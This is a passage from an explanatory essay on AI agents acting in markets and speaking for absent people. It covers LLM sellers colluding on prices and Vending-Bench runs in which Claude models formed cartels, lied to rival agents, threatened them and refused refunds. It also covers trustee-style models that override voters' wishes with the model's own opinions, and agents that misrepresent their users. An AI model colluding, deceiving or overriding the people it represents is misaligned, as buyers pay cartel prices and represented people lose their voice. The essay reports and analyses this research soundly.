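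Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. Prices were low in markets with one seller of each kind, but across all the mixed markets the index was not significantly lower than in unmixed markets. Gemini opened at $3.00 every time and tended to keep prices up. It also earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers it was paired with, because they slightly undercut it and took some of its customers. A penalty for the seller that raised the price may therefore fall on the one that profited less.

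These sellers also did little to punish one another. After round 30, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. Lee calculates that a seller could have raised its profit for one round by about 70% by dropping to $1.50 while the other three stayed at the joint-profit price. Some of these markets may not have been collusive by Calvano and colleagues' definition. The agents may have just stopped looking for a better price. If so, one aggressive newcomer could bring prices down, but until then buyers pay what a cartel would charge.

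Agents that can talk to each other may openly agree on prices. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Given a private channel, they started to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

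Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods also end up with the same price when they compete hard. The markup over wholesale cost is what matters to buyers, and Anthropic did not publish it for the runs without a private channel.

### Cartels in a vending machine game

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which several agents each manage a vending machine at the same location and try to make the most money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices there. Claude models also lied to other agents, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

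Anthropic traced this behaviour to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one that taught the model to resist hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models had, so Anderson's claim that the behaviours disappeared is too strong for the cartels. The comparison is also not a controlled experiment, since a new model can differ from the last one in many ways.

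The improvement did not last in Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking a truce can benefit customers, at least if the truce was about prices.

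Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. A developer that sells models to businesses therefore has a commercial reason to restore some of the training it removed, and the people who would pay the higher prices are not its customers.

### Petrol stations

The simulated customers in these games cannot organise, complain or shop in another town. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because researchers rarely know which software each seller uses.

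Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the German petrol stations that used adaptive pricing software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. A station's profits might have been about to rise for other reasons when it adopted the software. To address this, the team used adoption decisions at the company's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

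The 28% rise in margins comes from the 2020 version of the study and applied only where both of two competing stations adopted the software. Where only one did, Assad and colleagues found no change in the market's average margin. Margins also did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which should have gained too if the software had simply been better at predicting demand. This pattern suggests that the software reduced competition between stations that both used it.

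That does not show how it did so. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. But Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that all sellers' prices can rise simply because one has faster pricing technology than another. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if it knows the fast one will match it within minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses another possibility, that stations coordinate through a shared software supplier. Only some of these explanations involve anything a court would recognise as an agreement.

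### Rents and RealPage

The best-known American case involves a shared supplier, the Texas company RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their rents and vacancies, and that its software used the data to help them keep rents high. A tenant could compare several buildings without knowing that the same software had recommended the rent in each.

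Estimates of the cost to tenants differ widely. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put the rent increase at about $25 a month per affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that tenants in buildings using such software paid about $70 a month more, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been if the landlords had competed, which nobody can observe.

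RealPage denies that it caused rents to rise. It says landlords remain free to reject its recommendations and often do, that the software sometimes recommends a lower rent, and that the real problem is a shortage of housing. There is some evidence for the claim about lower rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used pricing software raised rents faster when demand was strong but also lowered them faster when it was weak, as a well-informed competitor would. But a landlord who rejects half the recommendations may still charge more because of the other half, so tenants may have paid too much even if landlords were free to refuse.

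In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. It would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine and no payment to tenants. Tenants had sued separately, and in 2025 more than two dozen landlords and property managers agreed to pay them a total of over $141 million.

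States have gone further. New York passed a law in 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that gathers and analyses data from several landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids companies in any industry to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's prices.

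These rules fit a company that collects data from competitors much better than they fit two shops whose chatbots watch each other's public prices. A violation of American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and the shopkeepers in Fish and colleagues' example never made one. Daniel Glad, an official at the Justice Department, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But it is unclear what he could charge companies with if each had only asked its own software to maximise profit.

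Telling the software not to collude may not be enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated markets in which pairs of language models chose how much of two goods to produce. An outside system that enforced rules reduced collusion, while a ban in the models' instructions did not. In the die-roll experiments, by contrast, an explicit ban on misreporting worked better than any other warning. The reason may be that a false report is a single act the model can recognise, while high prices can result from hundreds of small decisions that each look like a sensible response to the one before.

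Buyers' own agents might offer some protection by searching more widely for a good price. However, *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. The platform might learn which position on a page makes an agent more likely to choose a product, and the seller might learn which description does, so the shopper can end up paying more without any contact between the two.

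### Settlements that are safe for the principals

Some researchers want to give agents better ways to avoid damaging fights. One proposal is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

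In their example, two countries border a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
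| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army loses 5 to any country that has one, so both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −5. The countries may not be able to predict whether they will go to war, because each representative wants to demand the desert if the other won't.

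The countries can avoid the war without predicting anything. Each tells its representative not to raise an army, on condition that the other country does the same. Each also tells its representative to bargain as though two conflicting demands would still leave each side with −5. The representatives now face a choice with the same structure as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same demands. If only one side would have demanded the desert, it still gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both would have demanded it, they now get 1 each instead of −5.

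The method depends on the pretence, because without it both representatives would see that demanding had become harmless and would always demand. Each country would then get 1, less than the 2 it would have received whenever its rival backed down. The method also requires that each side can see the other's instructions and that the representatives are bound by them, which may be easier with software than with human diplomats.

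The improvement is safe only for the principals. Suppose the two parties are companies competing for a market, and the army stands for their ability to fight a price war. Say buyers gain 15 from a price war and nothing otherwise.

| What the agents demand | Companies before | Companies after | Buyers before | Buyers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the market | −5 and −5 | 1 and 1 | 15 | 0 |
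| One demands it | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither company ever does worse under the new instructions, and both do better whenever they would have fought. In that case the companies gain 12 between them but the buyers lose 15, so the total falls from 5 to 2. The invented 15 is plausible, since buyers in the two-seller market also lost more from high prices than the sellers gained.

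The method does not favour settling at others' expense. People living in the desert would presumably be glad to avoid a war, and patients would be glad if a hospital and an insurer settled sooner. But as in delegation games, the calculation includes only the principals.

### Contracts between agents

Agents can also avoid conflict by making binding promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over.

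In the main version, players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but could break the promise later. Across six models, each playing against a copy of itself, players broke 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the first move. Another model turned the deal into structured data, which the game carried out automatically. The players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract left in ordinary language. Players with an ordinary-language contract often refused further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

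On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This is encouraging for people with little bargaining power, but the stronger players may have missed a chance to demand more in return. In another version, players could promise each other points instead of moves, and on 39% of the unequal boards the contract gave points to only one player.

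CT-Bench has no third party, so it cannot show what such contracts do to outsiders, though Wyse and colleagues suggest adding players to study collusion. In the two-seller market, for example, a seller that undercuts the joint-profit price gains about $7 in that round, so a contract that automatically charged it $8 would make undercutting unprofitable. Courts refuse to enforce such agreements, which is one reason cartels break up, but agents that can hold a deposit and pay it out themselves would not need a court.

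The same kind of contract that stops a hospital and an insurer from going back on a fair settlement could therefore also hold a cartel together. Anyone enforcing a rule against harmful contracts would have to examine their terms and whom they harm. Checking this is easier when the contract is written in a form an inspector can read than when the agents reached an understanding by watching each other's prices or settled the matter privately with a performance contest.

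### Letting everyone affected bargain

If outsiders lose because they are not part of the agreement, one answer is to let them join it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the people affected by a harmful activity can reach an efficient agreement with those who carry it out.

In the earlier example of the two cars and the beachfront residents, sharing out the routes is worth 2 to the passengers and costs the residents 5. If the cars have a right to use the beach road, the residents can pay the passengers 3 to stay on the motorway, and both groups gain. If the residents have a right to quiet, the passengers stay on the motorway anyway, because compensating the residents would cost more than sharing out the routes is worth. The beach road is quiet in both cases, but the residents are 3 poorer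 when the cars have the right to use it.

In practice, the residents would have to find the passengers, agree on a price and check that the cars complied, all for a single trip. This is usually more trouble than the quiet is worth. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi et al., 2025) discusses how AI agents could sharply reduce this effort by searching, negotiating and writing contracts on people's behalf. A resident's agent could then make offers to passing cars all day without disturbing her. The paper also predicts new problems, including congestion when agents flood a market with messages.

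Making bargaining easy would solve only part of the problem, because what the residents will pay still depends on how much money they have. If quiet matters to them as much as the example assumes but they can spare only 1, the cars will take the beach road. Coase's argument concerns efficiency, which economists usually measure by what people would pay, so a poor resident's lost sleep may count for less than a rich passenger's view.

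Some rights should also not be for sale. Buyers in the two-seller market lose $39 from high prices, and the sellers gain $23, so in principle the buyers could pay the sellers $30 a round to compete. But each of the 100 buyers would owe 30 cents and would prefer that the others pay. If they collected the money, other sellers would learn that threatening to form a cartel is profitable. Antitrust law avoids this by giving buyers the benefit of competition for free.

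An affected person must also be able to take part in the negotiation. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a common set of messages for agents that work for different principals. Each agent announces what it plans to do before acting. If two plans clash, the system records the conflict and can refer it to a human arbiter. In a test with three agents reviewing code, the protocol cut coordination time from 69 seconds to 3. It might have prevented the fight over the backend, because each agent would have known from the start what the others were trying to do.

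However, the system rejects messages from anyone who has not registered as a participant. This is a sensible way to stop strangers from flooding or sabotaging a negotiation, but it also means that a customer who depends on the service cannot object unless somebody has invited her agent. Qian and colleagues give the example of family members' agents planning a holiday. A neighbour the family expects to feed the cat would not be in the session.

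Copyright gives some idea of who gets to bargain in a new market. By April 2026, holders of rights in text, music and other works had made about 280 licensing deals with AI companies, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Jurcys and Fenwick cite concerns that licensing leaves out individual creators, and propose that creators use agents to negotiate access, credit and payment. They expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion among these agents, so they want the agents supervised through laws, technical rules and institutions.

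An agent would make it easier for a photographer to ask for a licence fee. But one photograph adds almost nothing to a model trained on billions of images, so the AI company can refuse her terms and lose very little. If she joins thousands of other photographers, the company has more reason to negotiate, but their agents would then be agreeing on a price with one another. She can also ask to be paid only if she finds out that the company wants her work or has already used it.

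## Giving absent people a representative

A photographer can send an agent to argue for her licence fee, while a resident asleep beside the beach road or a patient under anaesthetic has nobody to send. Somebody could speak for them when agents settle matters that concern them, but it must first be clear who is entitled to a say.

### Who is entitled to a say

Many theorists of democracy start from the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle anyone would find, but he saw that it could justify letting foreigners take part in a country's elections. A friend in Latin America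 had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that the principle has no stopping point. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument in order to criticise the principle. The two self-driving cars show how it works:

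1. Suppose that only the people whom a decision actually affects get a say in it.
2. If a car takes the beach road, it disturbs the people who live there. If both cars take the motorway, they disturb the people beside the motorway. Nobody can tell who was entitled to a say until the cars have chosen.
3. Both groups had something at stake, so the principle has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect.
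4. The options include things that nobody has proposed. Any dollar or hour could go to some other use that would help somebody else.
5. So almost everyone in the world has a claim to a say in almost every decision.

Goodin accepts this conclusion as an ideal and would settle for whatever workable arrangement comes closest. Lagerspetz replies that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, and on this reading they can't use it to do that. The largest manageable group also isn't always the next best thing to asking everyone, because the reasons against asking the whole world may also apply to asking the whole country.

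Goodin also thinks that including too many people does no harm, since those with no stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that if a thousand people have a stake and a million don't, the million will often vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere. Even if the million did vote at random, the gap between the two sides would typically be around a thousand votes, so the thousand with a stake would lose about one time in six even when they were unanimous.

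A narrower principle, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone whom an authority can bind and, if necessary, coerce. It has helped to extend the vote. Olympe de Gouges argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. In a later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin points out that the principle also applies across borders, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

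Another option is to count only serious effects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, appeals to a basic wish to have "a say in decisions that significantly affect my life". Angell and Huseby (2020) note in *The All Affected Principle* that this leaves open which interests count and how likely the effect has to be.

| Outsider | Could the decision affect her? | Does the decision-maker have authority over her? | Is the effect serious? |
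|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whose surgery an insurer refuses | Yes, along with every member whose premiums pay for the plan | Partly, since the plan's terms bind her, but the insurer is not a government | Yes |
| Tenant whose landlord uses pricing software | Yes, along with everyone who might have rented the flat | No, she can leave, though moving is costly | Perhaps, at an estimated $25 to $70 a month |
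| Resident beside a road | Yes, along with residents on every other route | No | Not from one car, but possibly from a thousand |

Counting every possible effect includes all three people, but also so many others that it gives no guidance. The test of authority suits governments, but it misses most of what companies' agents do, because those agents can harm people without giving them orders. Counting serious effects fits the patient best. It leaves out the resident if each car's software makes a separate choice, since no single choice harms her much. To protect her, one would have to apply the test to the general rule the software uses to pick routes.

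Besides a vote, Fung and Gray count weaker forms of influence as a say, such as a right to speak, a union that bargains for its members, or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on others. The patient has a strong claim to answer the insurer's reasons before it refuses her surgery. Other members of the plan have a weaker claim, perhaps to comment on its general rules. Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire", meaning that somebody should investigate if a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it.

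### What makes someone a representative

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin described representation as making present someone who is absent. Some theories define it by *authorisation*, the permission a representative receives beforehand, and others by *accountability*, the need to answer for the results afterwards. Pitkin thought neither was enough, because the first allows a representative to do almost anything once authorised, and the second allows almost anything until the representative has to answer for it. She argued that a representative must also act in the interests of the people represented, respond to their wishes, and have a good explanation when the two conflict.

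By these standards, a hospital that appeals an insurer's refusal to cover a patient's surgery is usually her ally but not her representative. It wants the surgery to go ahead, but it also wants the revenue, and she cannot replace it halfway through the dispute.

Theorists also disagree about how far representatives should follow instructions. A *delegate* does what the people represented would do themselves, while a *trustee* uses independent judgement about what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them. If a patient wants 18 sessions of physical therapy, a delegate would ask for all 18, while a trustee might accept 12 if that meant she could start next week.

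Many people speak for others who never chose them. Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), describes charities and campaigners as claiming to represent people, who can accept or reject the claim. If a tenants' group speaks for every tenant in a city, a tenant who disagrees can join it or contradict it in public. She can't do either if a landlord's software generates "the tenants' view" in a private report. Lagerspetz makes a similar distinction for people not yet born. Someone can speak for their interests, and this may lead to better decisions, but it doesn't count as participation, because the unborn cannot authorise anybody.

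### How courts speak for people who cannot

Courts regularly appoint representatives for people who cannot choose their own. In American child abuse and neglect cases, a *guardian ad litem*, often a lawyer or trained volunteer, speaks for the child. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection can appoint a *deputy* to make decisions for an adult who lacks the mental capacity to make them.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat an adult as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her decide have failed. Whoever then decides for her must act in her best interests, involve her as far as possible, and consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values. A public office supervises deputies, and the court can remove them. In the United States, many courts ask the person deciding for a patient to choose what she would have chosen (*substituted judgement*), and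 to consider her best interests only when her wishes are unknown. Substituted judgement is roughly the delegate's standard, and best interests the trustee's.

Human stand-ins are not very good at predicting people's wishes. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly guessed which treatment a patient would want in imagined situations 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand. A model could plausibly guess more accurately. But a guardian's position rests on more than accurate guesses. A court has given the guardian authority, the guardian has to listen to the person, and someone outside the relationship can end the guardianship. These protections can fail, and some guardians have stolen from the people in their care.

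### Training a model to stand in for somebody

Most research on AI representatives concentrates on accuracy. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a representative need not copy the person's words. It has to lead to an equivalent outcome. They measure how far a stand-in falls short of this by

gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with the stand-in )

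τ is the procedure for reaching a decision, ω is the outcome, and Q is how much each participant values it. L measures the distance between the two sets of expected values, and the maximum selects the worst case. A perfect representative has a gap of zero. It can be blunter or politer than the person it represents, as long as this does not change how much the participants value the outcome.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each of 1,662 sessions, three to five people wrote opinions on a question such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. An AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The team trained two language models, both now several generations old, to write the criticism in a person's place, and tested them on 462 people who were not in the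 training data.

One participant had accepted the idea of a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The smaller trained model wrote on his behalf that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". The larger one wrote that the tax should not be so severe that people leave. The models did best when they were given what a person had written on other questions. Giving them only the person's age, income, religion and similar facts helped much less. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to represent strangers using public statistics.

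When trained stand-ins wrote the criticism in place of a whole group, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. But another model estimated this agreement, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The stand-ins wrote only the criticism, and the real people had already given their opinions on the question.

Replacing one person's criticism with a model's made little difference, whichever model wrote it. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. This shows a limit of the definition, because when a procedure gives no weight to someone's criticism, her stand-in can write anything without changing the outcome and still look like an excellent representative. The test therefore has to include procedures in which her criticism would have affected the outcome. The researchers intend their models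 for trying out procedures before real use, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

### Voting for people who miss the vote

If an absent principal has taken part before, an agent can learn from the record of that participation. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates a group that votes repeatedly under rules that give more weight to people who have often lost.

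Such rules go wrong when people are absent. Under one of them, each of 20 voters gains one unit of weight every round, and those who supported the winning option lose 20 units between them. If ten people supported it, each loses 2 units, for a net loss of one that round. Someone who is absent never supports the winning option, so she loses nothing. After ten missed rounds she has gained ten units, and she returns with far more influence than the people who turned up.

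Shah and colleagues gave each absent voter a delegate that inferred from her earlier votes how much she cared about qualities such as cost. In each of 100 simulations, a majority of 14 voters and a minority of 6 chose among five options over 50 rounds. The team measured fairness by how evenly influence was spread and how long any voter went without an outcome she approved of. With delegates, the results were about as fair as if everyone had voted, as long as voters missed no more than half the rounds.

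The simulation makes the delegates' task easier than it would be in reality. The simulated voters score each option by adding up its qualities, as the delegates assume, and the voters' preferences never change. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds, particularly after talking to others. The method also needs past votes, and residents who have never been consulted have none.

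With little information about a person, a model falls back on its guess about people in general. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, express this as

expected stated view = λ × true view + (1 − λ) × μ

where μ is the model's guess before it knows anything about the person, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as she tells it more. In their model, two people each have a representative, and the decision is the average of the two stated views.

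Suppose views run from 0 to 100, the model's guess is 50, and each person has told it enough for λ to be one half.

| True views | Stated views | Decision if the people take part | Decision through representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 90 | 65 and 70 | 85 | 67.5 |
| 80 and 30 | 65 and 40 | 55 | 52.5 |

Two people who share an unusual view lose the most, because both representatives shift that view towards the middle. When the two people disagree, the errors partly cancel, and the person at 30 even gets a slightly better result than he would by taking part himself. Chen and colleagues prove that representatives never reduce the pair's total loss from decisions they dislike, though the time saved may make up for it. They also find that people who agree tend to tell their representatives less, since each relies on the other to explain. A group with an uncommon shared need could easily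 end up with representatives who barely mention it.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, which real people have used, where agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. An agent first interviews its user and writes down what it learns. It then checks the open discussions at intervals the user has set, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and submits an opinion. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group. Every agent ranks the proposals, and a voting method that compares them in pairs picks a winner. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent looks again.

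Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

The opinions that agents submitted on their own initiative were too similar. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, they averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747. The interview average comes from only 33 opinions, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. The pattern still fits Chen and colleagues' model, in which an agent fills the gaps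 in its knowledge of a person with a general guess.

The winning statements were acceptable but vague. Low and colleagues had two language models judge them against statements that a single model had written directly from the opinions. One judge predicted that the agents would prefer the site's version 62% of the time, and the other predicted 93%. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, the site's statements scored 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model asked to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge predicted that few agents would recognise them as their own position. No human users took part in this comparison.

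Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A correction changes what the agent will write in future but not the similar opinions it has already submitted in older discussions, so the more an agent has written, the more its user has to find and fix.

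### What people want and what is good for them

Habermolt's agents are meant to be delegates. Fulay and colleagues examined what happens when a model acts as a trustee instead. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models, all now old, how each voter would vote on a range of policies. This was the delegate's vote. For the trustee's vote, the models estimated how good "yes" and "no" would be for the voter in each of six five-year periods, and the team added these up as

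U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

The closer α is to 1, the more the distant future counts. Suppose there are only two periods, and "yes" is worth 40 now and 80 later, while "no" is worth 60 now and 50 later. "Yes" wins by 120 to 110 if α is 1, but "no" wins by 85 to 80 if α is one half.

The team also asked each model for its own opinion, without any voter in mind. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that weighted the long term heavily moved towards their model's own opinion.

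| Model | Delegate's votes that matched the model's own view | Trustee's votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Among the imaginary voters, agreement with the models' views rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. The change was also much larger for voters with incomes under $50,000 than for those earning over $100,000. A trustee of this kind would override poorer and more conservative people most often, while claiming to act in their interest.

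Fulay and colleagues see a benefit too. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccines and carbon emissions, trustees usually moved towards the experts' views. But the models' own views already matched the experts' on all these subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees were weighing the evidence about each voter's interests or just voting their own opinions again. A better test would use subjects where a model's opinion is known to be wrong.

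The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served them well. A real patient could at least say whether she prefers 12 sessions next week or 18 next month.

### Agents that answer to their users

Even an accurate agent may not be loyal. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media will probably also control the most popular agents. The paper distinguishes representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who move between the sides. Today's platforms are go-betweens that serve their own interests and set the rules for everyone they connect. A *platform agent* would do the same while knowing much more about its user, and could steer her towards sellers who pay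 for it.

Kapoor and colleagues want people to have *agent advocates* instead, which would act only for the user and run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. They propose three kinds of support:

- **Models and computing power.** Governments would help to provide capable models that no platform owns, along with affordable computers to run them.
- **Common standards.** Agents would carry credentials showing what they can do and who is responsible for them. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud, collusion and harm to other people.
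- **Competition rules.** Regulators would stop platforms from shutting out users' agents, and would let users take their data to a different agent.

The last rule matters for accountability because an agent that has learned about its user for years is hard to replace if the new agent has to start with no knowledge of that user.

Kapoor and colleagues answer several objections to their plan. One is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and a company that sells advocates could later turn them into platform agents. They reply that open models would make users less dependent on any one company's promises. Earlier attempts to weaken the platforms' hold on users mostly failed because leaving was too much trouble, but an agent could do much of the work. They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability, which might protect people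 with weaker agents.

They acknowledge that advocates would not solve problems that arise between agents. A patient's advocate could ask for her full record and notice that her doctor had first wanted 18 sessions, and a tenant's advocate could compare rents across the city and help tenants organise. The resident's advocate could object to the traffic, but nothing in the plan obliges the cars' agents to take the objection into account. Loyal advocates could also make other people worse off, as the loyal agents in delegation games did. The clearinghouses are the only part of the plan meant to protect people outside the deal.

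### Why an accurate guess may not be enough

Correctly predicting what someone wants doesn't replace her consent. Even if a model can tell with 95% accuracy that a patient would accept a risky operation, the surgeon still has to ask her. When a patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, a good prediction is better than a relative's poor one, and patients could authorise its use in advance. But people can give permission in advance without knowing what it will be used for. Habermolt's users agreed to have an agent, which then joined discussions they might not have known existed, and a bystander hasn't even agreed to have an agent.

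A person also needs to be able to get rid of a bad representative. The patient can stop using an appeal tool, but the resident cannot dismiss software that a mapping company runs on behalf of "local people", and she may not even know about it. Somebody else could dismiss it for her, as a court can remove a guardian. A public body could question 200 randomly chosen residents each year, which would estimate residents' views to within about 7 percentage points, and replace the software if it represented those views badly. Legal duties of loyalty could also help, but somebody would still have to check that the software was meeting them.

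The check matters more when one model speaks for many people. If 100 human representatives each misjudge their person's view by about 10 points, some too high and some too low, the average will be off by only about 1 point. If 100 copies of a model all lean 10 points the same way, the average will be off by 10, and adding more copies won't reduce the error. Fulay and colleagues warn of a *monoculture*, in which many decisions depend on the same algorithm. Human representatives share biases too, especially those from the same class or profession. Using several models may not correct a shared bias, since the agents hosted outside Habermolt were no more varied than its own. Interviewing people about the topic seems to help more.

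Low and colleagues also worry that agents could misrepresent their users while creating an "appearance of broad participation". A company might simulate its neighbours, find that the simulated neighbours approve, and cancel the public meeting. If it didn't like the first result, it could change the instructions and run the simulation again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think AI summaries of public opinion can help a group understand itself, and compare the summaries to a compass. They oppose using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions politicians have already made.

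The best defence of simulated voices is that many decisions would otherwise involve no consultation. A car cannot consult residents before each turn. A simulation could still help the people who write the car's routing rules, provided that it is used only to start consultations and never to replace them. If the model predicts that residents would object to a route, the company has to ask them. If it predicts that they would not mind, the company learns very little, since a model with no information about the street would often make the same prediction. This rule is close to Fung and Gray's tripwire, and to the English rule that one must try to help a person decide before deciding for her. Asking residents costs money and may produce an unwelcome answer, so companies are unlikely to adopt such a rule unless somebody can make them.

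## Who answers for the harm, and the right to a human decision

A company has little reason to consult the people its software affects unless it may have to answer to them later. The law of agency, which governs acting through somebody else, mostly makes companies answer to those they do business with. Everyone else must rely on the law of negligence and defective products, or on newer rights to an explanation and a human decision. Claims under those laws usually depend on identifying one company that was at fault or made the decision, which can be hard when two companies' agents produced the result together.

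### A relation of three parties

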